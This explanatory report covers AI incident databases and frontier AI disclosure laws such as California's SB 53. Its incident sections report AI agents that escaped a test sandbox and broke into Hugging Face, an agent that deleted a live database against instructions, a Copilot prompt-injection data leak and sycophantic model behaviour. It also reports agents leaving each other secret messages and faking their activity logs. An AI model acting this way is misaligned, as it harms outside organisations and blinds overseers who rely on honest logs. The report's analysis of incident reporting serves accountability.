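Carmakers have to report crashes, but most companies that develop or use AI have no duty to tell the public when it causes harm. Non-profit groups have tried to fill the gap by collecting news stories about AI failures. The best known of these collections is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started as a spreadsheet in 2018. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, when McGregor described it to a US government workshop in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

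McGregor took the idea from aviation, where specialist investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that the whole industry can avoid repeating them. The AIID has no investigators and relies mostly on journalists' reporting.

### From news story to incident

Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and an editor decides whether it belongs there. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the editors work. An incident is an alleged harm to people, property or the environment, or a near miss, in which an AI system played a part. Uber's self-driving cars running red lights qualified as a near miss. The editors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred and do not investigate whether the AI caused it.

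Editors then group all reports about the same event under one incident number. McGregor (2020) argues in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that readers should see several accounts because people often disagree about what happened, and that a wider range of wording makes an incident easier to find in a search. Some incidents have a single report and one has 58. Editors use a neural network to spot new submissions about events already in the database (AI Incident Database, *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*). *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a newer method for doing this.

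It is often unclear where one incident ends and another begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards because some children went into foster care. An editor could record this as one incident or as one for every family. A translation program that makes the same sexist error for thousands of people raises a similar problem. The AIID classifies a repeat with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a "variant" of the original incident. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on editorial policy.

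The AI Incident Database's coverage also depends on what a few people have time to read. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, has submitted 3,336 reports, around half the total, according to the website's submission leaderboard. Almost all the reports are in English. One frequent submitter told researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

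Several organisations have designed ways to classify the incidents. A scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts them by harm, and separates tangible harms such as injuries from intangible ones. Another scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and marks each cause as known or possible. The AIID hosts both because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Classification takes skilled people a long time. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, CSET's scheme covered 214 of more than 750 incidents, and Goals, Methods, and Failures covered 188. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the schemes on the site covered the whole database.

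Other databases use the same kind of news coverage but collect it differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated monitor that groups news articles into incidents and "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. AIAAIC, an independent project, has people select its entries and also covers controversies about algorithms and automation. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reported in 2025 that the OECD monitor was adding about 330 incident reports a month, while the AIID had 1,140 incidents in all, a total the OECD would pass in under four months at that rate. The difference mostly reflects how the two databases collect and count events, so neither total is a good measure of how often AI causes harm.

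### Who uses the AI Incident Database

The database's website lists product developers, public relations managers, researchers and the general public among its users. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) adds central banks, intergovernmental organisations, compliance startups, companies, consultants and teachers. The post reports over 400,000 active users in 2025. In November 2025, the site transferred enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database.

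These figures show high demand but not who benefits. The post does not break down users by type or define an active user, so someone who clicked on a search result and left may count the same as a compliance officer who visits every week. The post is also an appeal for money, which is a strong reason to present the most impressive figures.

Computer programs may account for much of the traffic. Even if all 400,000 of the year's users had visited in November, each would have had to download the equivalent of a fifth of the database. Few people would read that much, although images and code on web pages add to the total. McGregor also raised this possibility, attributing the next month's surge in hosting costs to "users (and agents?)". The AIID could learn more by studying its server logs, as researchers did to find hedge funds among the readers of company filings.

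Some uses of incident databases are easier to trace. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, had machine-learning students browse ten incidents, choose one and work out who was responsible and who was harmed. The exercise improved the students' understanding of AI harms and made the problem seem more urgent to them. The OECD drew on the AI Incident Database's work when it designed a common format for reporting incidents. That format led two standards bodies to start developing their own standards.

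Journalists also use the database, though not always carefully. In early 2026, a post on the AIID's blog said deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline described deepfake fraud as happening "on an industrial scale" and attributed this to a "study", although the source was an informal blog post. Journalists were similarly careless with chemical data when they used pounds of chemicals to rank the worst polluters.

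### Sponsorship by the compliance industry

The AIID has never had a secure income. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $100,000, and the non-profit UL Research Institutes has supplied engineers and other support. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes public incident databases as dependent on volunteers and inconsistent donations. McGregor thinks charitable foundations are a poor source of money for routine maintenance, and in January 2026 turned to the compliance industry instead.

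The AI Incident Database (AIID) offered one-year trial sponsorships to a limited number of sponsors. They would receive "direct input into the development of the database", early and guaranteed access to its data, and opportunities to promote their brands. McGregor pointed out that a Google search for the database's web address returned a full page of advertisements. He suggested that the advertisers, who were already paying to reach people looking for AI incidents, sponsor the AIID directly.

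The first sponsor was Trustible, which sells software that helps companies track the AI they use and its risks. Under the agreement, Trustible can show AIID reports inside its product and alert customers to new incidents involving AI models, suppliers or uses like their own (Trustible, 2026). The company promised to have no say in which incidents the AIID records or how the editors evaluate them. That promise is compatible with "direct input" if sponsors advise only on matters such as features and data formats.

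The promise matters because Trustible gains when AI incidents appear frequent and serious. McGregor said in the announcement that the company's use of the data helped answer the question "why spend money on AI governance?" Alarming incidents also help the AIID raise money.

Trustible had built the matching system by August 2026, and *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) explains how it works. Kornilova works for Trustible, but the post says the company did not pay for it. Matching by product name works badly because a popular model is involved in incidents from many unrelated uses, while a different model used for the same purpose may fail in the same way. Trustible therefore has a language model write a short description of what the system in each incident was meant to do, as it might have been described before anything went wrong. The model also reduces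 a customer's description of its own system to the system's purpose. Software then compares the meanings of the two descriptions. This lets a company with a coding assistant learn of an incident in which a different assistant produced unlicensed code.

This service does more than resell records, and the AIID's data remain free. Early access is more questionable, since the SEC's paid feed gave subscribers an unfair lead over other investors. But most AIID entries describe events already in the news, so seeing them early gives subscribers little advantage. Guaranteed access could matter more if heavy traffic overloads the free site.

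Trustible also promised not to share customers' information without their written consent, so a customer can learn from the public record without adding its own failures to it. The sponsorship may prevent some harms and helps keep the database running, but it doesn't make the records more detailed. Neither McGregor's appeal nor the August post names another sponsor or gives the amount Trustible pays.

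### What researchers have learned

The records have been most useful for studying what happens after an AI system harms someone. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The AIID's editors had tagged 163 of the reports as responses from the organisations responsible, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements of the kind the editors wanted. The others recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators, or comments that journalists and regulators had obtained from the companies.

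In 45% of the incidents in the database, the same known organisation had developed and deployed the AI. Among incidents with a tagged response, the share was 33%. Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable culprit does not make a response more likely. This conclusion is tentative, because only 48 incidents had a tagged response and the tags did not separate companies' statements from everyone else's.

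The individual histories are more informative. After fake nude images of students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and a 14-year-old student lobbied politicians in Washington. State lawmakers promised legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Someone drafting a law on deepfakes could see from the reports where existing rules had failed the victims, even without knowing how the software worked.

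News reports are a much weaker guide to trends in safety. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrowed methods that health agencies use to track epidemics from incomplete data. They defined six phases for a type of incident, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They then tested whether reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) could identify the right phase for self-driving cars. They used California as a check because companies testing such cars there must report every collision.

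The AIID matched the official record little better than chance. The correlation between their monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The AIID had no incidents in more than half of the months, while the official record had collisions in every month. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in coverage, since the AIID's figures appear to have included Teslas under human supervision and a few cars outside California. The result, from a paper McGregor co-wrote, is still strong evidence against using news reports to measure risk.

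Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more by reading the reports than by just counting them. They identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads and the expansion and later withdrawal of its rival Cruise from AIID entries. But they served as the experts themselves and analysed the official data in the same paper, so this was not an independent test.

Their second case was deepfakes, for which no official count exists. After adjusting 296 incidents for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, which persisted when they varied their assumptions. But they measured popularity by the "stars" that programmers give projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, a poor measure of how many people use the software. They also changed the label for the latest period from "mitigated", as their classification rules required,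 to "unmitigated", because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

A language model can classify incidents much faster than people can. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool for this, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses a language model to sort 1,600 AIID incidents by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. Anyone can look up, for example, how many incidents involved discrimination. The tracker's developers have spot-checked the classifications but have not completed a systematic test of their accuracy, and they advise treating trends as indicative. Even perfect classification would not correct for incidents that journalists never covered.

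Designers of safety tests can make more practical use of incident records. *The Agent Incident Registry* contains 487 records up to September 2026, drawn from 17 kinds of source, including news, security advisories and court records. In each record, the registry distinguishes actual harm from a demonstration that harm was possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, which counts as actual harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data, which counts as a demonstration because there was no record of harm to any customer.

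The registry's finding that attack-based tests miss failures that don't involve an attacker is based on 92 records of such failures, 87 of which involved actual harm. All 1,054 cases in the comparison test involve an attacker. Test designers can use this finding without knowing how common the other failures are.

The registry can't show how common AI incidents are. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises this to 40%, mainly because many of the excluded records are demonstrations published by security researchers. The percentage therefore depends heavily on who publishes, and it doesn't measure the risk of using an agent.

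### What the records leave out

Knowing that an agent failed is much less useful than knowing why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. An investigator would want to see:

- the activity log, including the agent's written reasoning, to find out whether it noticed anything suspicious
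- documentation of the system, such as the developer's standing instructions and any filters on what the agent reads
- details of the agent's tools, to find out whether it had more access than the task required.

Each could call for a different repair, such as better filters or tighter permissions. News stories usually contain none of this information because journalists rarely have access to it. Even in the specialised agent registry, none of the 487 records establishes which tools the agent had access to, and for 390 of them the sources did not report whether any safeguard had worked.

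A proper investigation can produce far more information. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, regulators published detailed reports on the crash. The researcher Carl Macrae used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Richards and colleagues note that most incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) have no such reports.

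Sometimes even the developer is unsure of the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes to the model's training had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested that explanation from press coverage.

Publishing everything could compromise privacy, because an agent's logs may contain its user's messages and browsing history. Ezell and colleagues recommend including some information in the incident report and having companies keep more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it. The people who run a voluntary database can't require companies to hand over that material.

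The records also don't show how much AI is used, just as crash reports omit the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues warn that without such exposure data, people may conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common. Better figures would also benefit careful developers. McGregor argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one.

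### Whether developers have changed their products

There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer changing a product because of an entry in the AIID. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the project's work has helped thousands of researchers, teachers and engineers build safer systems, but gives no example of a changed product. Trustible's system could lead its customers to change how they use AI, but the August post reports no such change.

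No developer appears to have submitted a response directly to the AI Incident Database (AIID). The official statements that Richards and colleagues found come closest. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, and Google published another after its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazis. Both companies promised improvements, but they were reacting to public criticism rather than to the database, and neither explained in any detail what it had learned.

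Where organisations did make substantial changes, other pressures explain those changes better. Detroit police changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018. The AIID recorded these events, but there is no sign that it influenced either organisation's response.

This lack of evidence doesn't prove that the database has no effect. An engineer who reads about another company's failure and fixes the same fault leaves no public trace, and the engineer's employer may prefer not to disclose that the fault existed. Trustible could find out more by asking customers what they did after each alert.

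The AIID was originally meant to include more than news stories. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would collect and share their own records, but wrote in June 2026 that this "has not materialized in the way we hoped". The main reason given is legal liability, since a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while the parties to roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor expects such cases to make companies even more reluctant to keep records of harm.

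Security failures are easier to share, because companies and governments are used to exchanging information about attacks. In 2025 MITRE, a US non-profit, launched a site where companies can confidentially report incidents such as tampering with a model. McGregor advises governments to start by collecting reports of security incidents and add accidents later.

Companies are advised to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make a company's own products safer, and it is more realistic than expecting full publication. But a competitor whose product has the same fault would learn nothing from it, and McGregor set out in 2018 to stop companies from repeating one another's mistakes.

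## Frontier AI laws: what the public sees and what only government sees

California can require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their own failures, which a voluntary incident database cannot do. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish some information about catastrophic risks on their websites and send other information privately to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES).

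### What developers publish and what they send to the state

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer counts as large, and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

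| Information | Who must provide it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks | Large developers | Everyone |
| Basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | All frontier developers | Everyone |
| Summaries of risk assessments for each new model, with the results | Large developers | Everyone |
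| Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Large developers | OES |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | OES |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

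The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model may have become dangerous, whether outsiders help to assess it, and how the company protects its model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The legislature set no standard for the answers, but a large developer must comply with whatever framework it publishes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

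Developers publish risk assessments of particular models in a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report is due when the developer deploys the model, that is, makes it available to outsiders. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

The state is supposed to learn about internal models sooner. Large developers send OES their internal-use summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to OES needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

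Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which both developers and members of the public can report incidents. The agency must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's.

California exempted all developers' reports to OES from its public records law before anyone had filed one. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, an agency has to justify withholding particular material. California's exemption keeps the reports from the rivals and information resellers that send many requests to federal regulators, but also from journalists and safety researchers. OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

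From January 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The report may contain very little, because few companies train models on this scale and almost any detail about an incident could identify the developer.

### What changed before the final vote

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 as a compromise after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The earlier bill would have required outside audits and given the public redacted versions of companies' safety records.

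Legislators then weakened the compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists amendments printed only days before and explains that they responded to opponents' concerns. One amendment had developers send OES confidential summaries of their risk assessments of models used internally, instead of publishing the assessments as originally proposed.

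Other changes reduced the information that anyone would receive. The bill lost its requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and its protections for contractors who blew the whistle. Some kinds of critical safety incident came to count only if they caused harm. The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

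The annual incident summary changed more subtly. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the attorney general would publish it. The final law assigns the summary to OES, which must send it to the legislature and the governor but doesn't have to publish it. The committee's September analysis still describes the summary as public, and OES may well publish it.

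There are good reasons to protect some details of internal assessments, since an account of what an unreleased model can do might help a competitor plan its research or show a thief which model is worth stealing. But the committee warned that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. SB 53 already lets companies redact sensitive passages from the documents they publish, and legislators could have applied the same rule to internal assessments instead of withholding them entirely from the public.

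### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so an event outside one definition is outside all three. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. When New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, CalMatters (2025) cited a report that legislators would substantially rewrite it the next year, largely to match California's language.

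Some of the state laws also restrict what officials can do with the internal-use assessments they receive. Arnold and Llerena object that the federal government would usually lead the response to a national security threat, and that a warning is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office and national authorities. Serious harm to property can count as a serious incident, with no billion-dollar minimum like California's. Developers that sign a code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. These reports also go to officials, not the public. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share such information with the United States if the two sides first agree to keep it confidential.

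### Why the Hugging Face hack did not count

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models behind the agents included one already on the market and a more powerful, unreleased one. The incident was the first widely publicised test of California's law, and the state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

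SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

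The categories for tampering with weights and loss of control apply only when someone is hurt, and nobody was hurt in the hack. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. That leaves the deception category, and an incident has to meet every part of it.

When Arnold and Llerena examined that category in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported that an investigation by the research group METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make it hard to argue that the incident involved no deception.

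Sources disagree about whether the law's exclusion for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena's reading, that the exclusion arguably does not apply, fits the text better. The law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking skills and did not intend them to deceive the company or attack an outsider.

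The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI increase the damage a model could do, and that a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. One could reply that an unsupervised attack on a real company is the kind of warning the legislature had in mind. Both positions are reasonable because the law sets no test for how much risk is enough.

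Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OES later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair description of the law, but the law's design has a weakness. A developer has to establish deception and increased catastrophic risk before it has to give the state a date and a short description of the incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because officials need reports to find out whether an incident was dangerous.

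Wiener believes his vetoed bill would have covered the hack. SB 53 can also fail to cover an incident because of the model's size. Kyla Guru of Anthropic, another large AI developer, said at the August hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's recent incidents was not a frontier model. The law encourages reports about such models but does not require them. Guru asked whether the threshold should be lower, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

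### Who learned of the incidents, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own tests. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. A spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

No disclosure law required OpenAI to make that announcement, and it deserves some credit for telling the public. But the decision was not entirely voluntary, because the victim, Hugging Face, had already announced the attack and was trying to understand it. OpenAI could have stayed silent much more easily if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack.

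OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the announcement. Outsiders still know little about how the company responded, partly because of the terms it set for METR and Redwood Research, the two AI safety organisations it invited to investigate. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

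John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the company had brought in outside investigators because it did not want to mark its own homework. They provided an independent account of what the agents had done, but limits set by OpenAI kept them from asking the questions that reflected most directly on its management. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the researchers' report but said it hardly addressed the company's organisational failures.

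The public and some governments learned of other incidents much later. Mission Local cites a Reuters investigation that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, the magazine Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

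The delay in telling Australia was far longer than the 15 days that SB 53 allows, but the law would have required a report only to California, and only if the incident qualified. Its incident rules do not require a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's model has attacked it. That warning may be the most useful disclosure for a victim that needs to change passwords or check patients' records.

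### What public disclosure achieved

The best-documented safety benefit of OpenAI's announcement came at its rival Anthropic. Guru told the hearing that the announcement had prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. It halted testing, told the organisations, asked an outside group to review the incidents and then stopped running evaluations with open internet access.

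This is the kind of learning McGregor hoped the AI Incident Database would encourage. It also created value instead of moving it between competitors, because OpenAI lost nothing when Anthropic made its tests safer. A confidential report to OES would probably not have had the same effect. The law does not list other developers among those with whom the agency may share a report, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027, more than five months after OpenAI's announcement.

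Public discussion also produced better questions. Arnold and Llerena observe that employees of OpenAI and its rivals, academics and sceptics all analysed the published facts. People asked how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the models had received and whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A few officials reading a short report in private might have thought of some of these questions, but they would have had much less help.

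The publicity led to legal action against OpenAI and scrutiny from the US Senate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November he sued it, saying its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued in September to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI called that case "completely without merit", according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify before a Senate subcommittee, according to the subcommittee's chairman.

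A developer that has kept a similar incident secret faces none of this. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, though other companies may have had them too. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the companies that say the most about their failures will attract the most lawsuits and hostile questions, which gives the others a reason to say less. Requiring all companies to disclose failures would reduce this disadvantage, although it wouldn't protect a company from liability for the harm itself.

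### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

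That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack without requiring a death or $1 billion of damage. But it focuses on harm to outsiders, so it might miss a model that sabotaged its developer's own safety controls. The request also concerns what companies should monitor and protect rather than what the public may read, so California could adopt all of it and still keep every resulting report confidential.

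The changes could also help OpenAI commercially. The company has said that its own new safeguards require substantial engineering work and computing power, and have delayed its research. OpenAI can afford them, but smaller competitors may not be able to, as Darren Kimura, a chief executive, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI may sincerely want safer development and also welcome a rule that its rivals would find harder to follow. Legislators should judge the request on its merits, but they should get their estimate of its costs from someone other than OpenAI.

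### Do the rules burden start-ups?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that AI mandates burden start-ups and favour large companies. The firm invests in AI start-ups and profits if their costs stay low, but its concern is reasonable because the European accounting rules that Breuer and colleagues studied hurt smaller innovators most.

SB 53 largely avoids the problem through its thresholds. Most start-ups never train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so they have no obligations to the state under the law. A start-up that adapts another company's large model should also be exempt, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself uses.

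A small company that trains a frontier model has to publish only seven basic facts about it, including a website address and a way to get in touch. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. Writing a page of basic facts costs little compared with the computing power needed to train such a model.

The more expensive duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so a company that spent $1 million a year on them would be spending at most 0.2% of its revenue. OpenAI's proposals include monitoring every training run, which could cost far more than writing a report. The argument about start-ups is therefore much stronger against new security requirements than against the existing disclosure rules.

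The revenue threshold may exempt too many developers. A company that has raised billions from investors but hasn't begun selling a product can train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. Under the law, these recommendations are meant to make sure that the stricter rules reach "well-resourced" developers.

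### Can the state check what it receives?

The main argument for SB 53 comes from the expert working group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group noted that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers also know more than anyone else about their models' risks. The group argued that if developers share that knowledge, policymakers and outside experts can oversee them without stifling innovation.

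The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, develops this argument in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check their claims.

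Critics reply that the law gives developers a reputation for responsible conduct without much checking. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained at the August hearing that people had presented SB 53 as California's answer to AI cyberattacks. She said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Calvin wants mandatory audits, which SB 1047 would have required. Other critics told CalMatters in 2025 that even if perfectly enforced, the law would not address harms such as disinformation and discrimination, which fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

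So far, the state has done little visible checking under SB 53. OES must review the reports it receives, but that review can't reveal an incident that a developer decides not to report. Legislators removed the auditors who might have found such an incident. In the Hugging Face case, OES had no report to examine, so the state turned to a subpoena from the attorney general.

Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a first step, and want California to build its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer went to OES, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. The expertise needed to check AI companies is evidently scarce, and people who have it often end up working for those companies.

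Published documents let outsiders do some of the checking. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and violating its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune, 2026). Whether or not the group was right, it could make the accusation because the commitments were public. Nobody outside government can compare OpenAI's private summaries with its conduct in the same way. Even for public commitments, only the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty.

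### Trade secrets in safety documents

The public documents could also become less informative, because SB 53 lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Hattingh (2025) argues that this exemption could severely weaken the law. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. Even knowledge of what doesn't work can qualify. For example, if a developer invented a quick safety test that a rival could copy after hearing the basic idea, the developer could lawfully redact the whole test. Readers then could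 not judge whether the test was any good.

Companies might also claim trade secrecy for information that is merely embarrassing, as critics suspect Tesla of doing in its crash reports. Shortly before California's SB 53 became law, Hattingh compared it with bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois. Only the California bill did not let the attorney general request an unredacted copy. None of the four had a procedure for the state to challenge a redaction.

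Hattingh would bar developers from using trade secrecy to hide information that people need to understand a catastrophic risk, but would still let them redact it for security reasons. Hattingh would also let the attorney general contest a redaction once the company has had a chance to defend it or suggest another way of informing the public.

Legislators have a reason to act soon, because a lenient rule today could give AI developers a legal argument against a stricter one later. US courts treat trade secrets as property, and the Constitution limits the government's power to take property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not freely publish pesticide data it had received from Monsanto under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data the company submitted after the promise had ended.

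The same reasoning applies even more directly to reports that only the government sees. California has promised to keep developers' internal-use summaries confidential. If legislators decide in a few years to make these summaries public, they can change the rule for future ones, but companies will have a strong case for keeping the old ones secret.

Omission may be a bigger problem than redaction. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach and summarize their assessments. A developer can leave an awkward detail out of a summary, with no redaction mark to show that anything is missing. Readers would need more specific rules about what a summary must contain, since a public-interest exception would not help with omissions.

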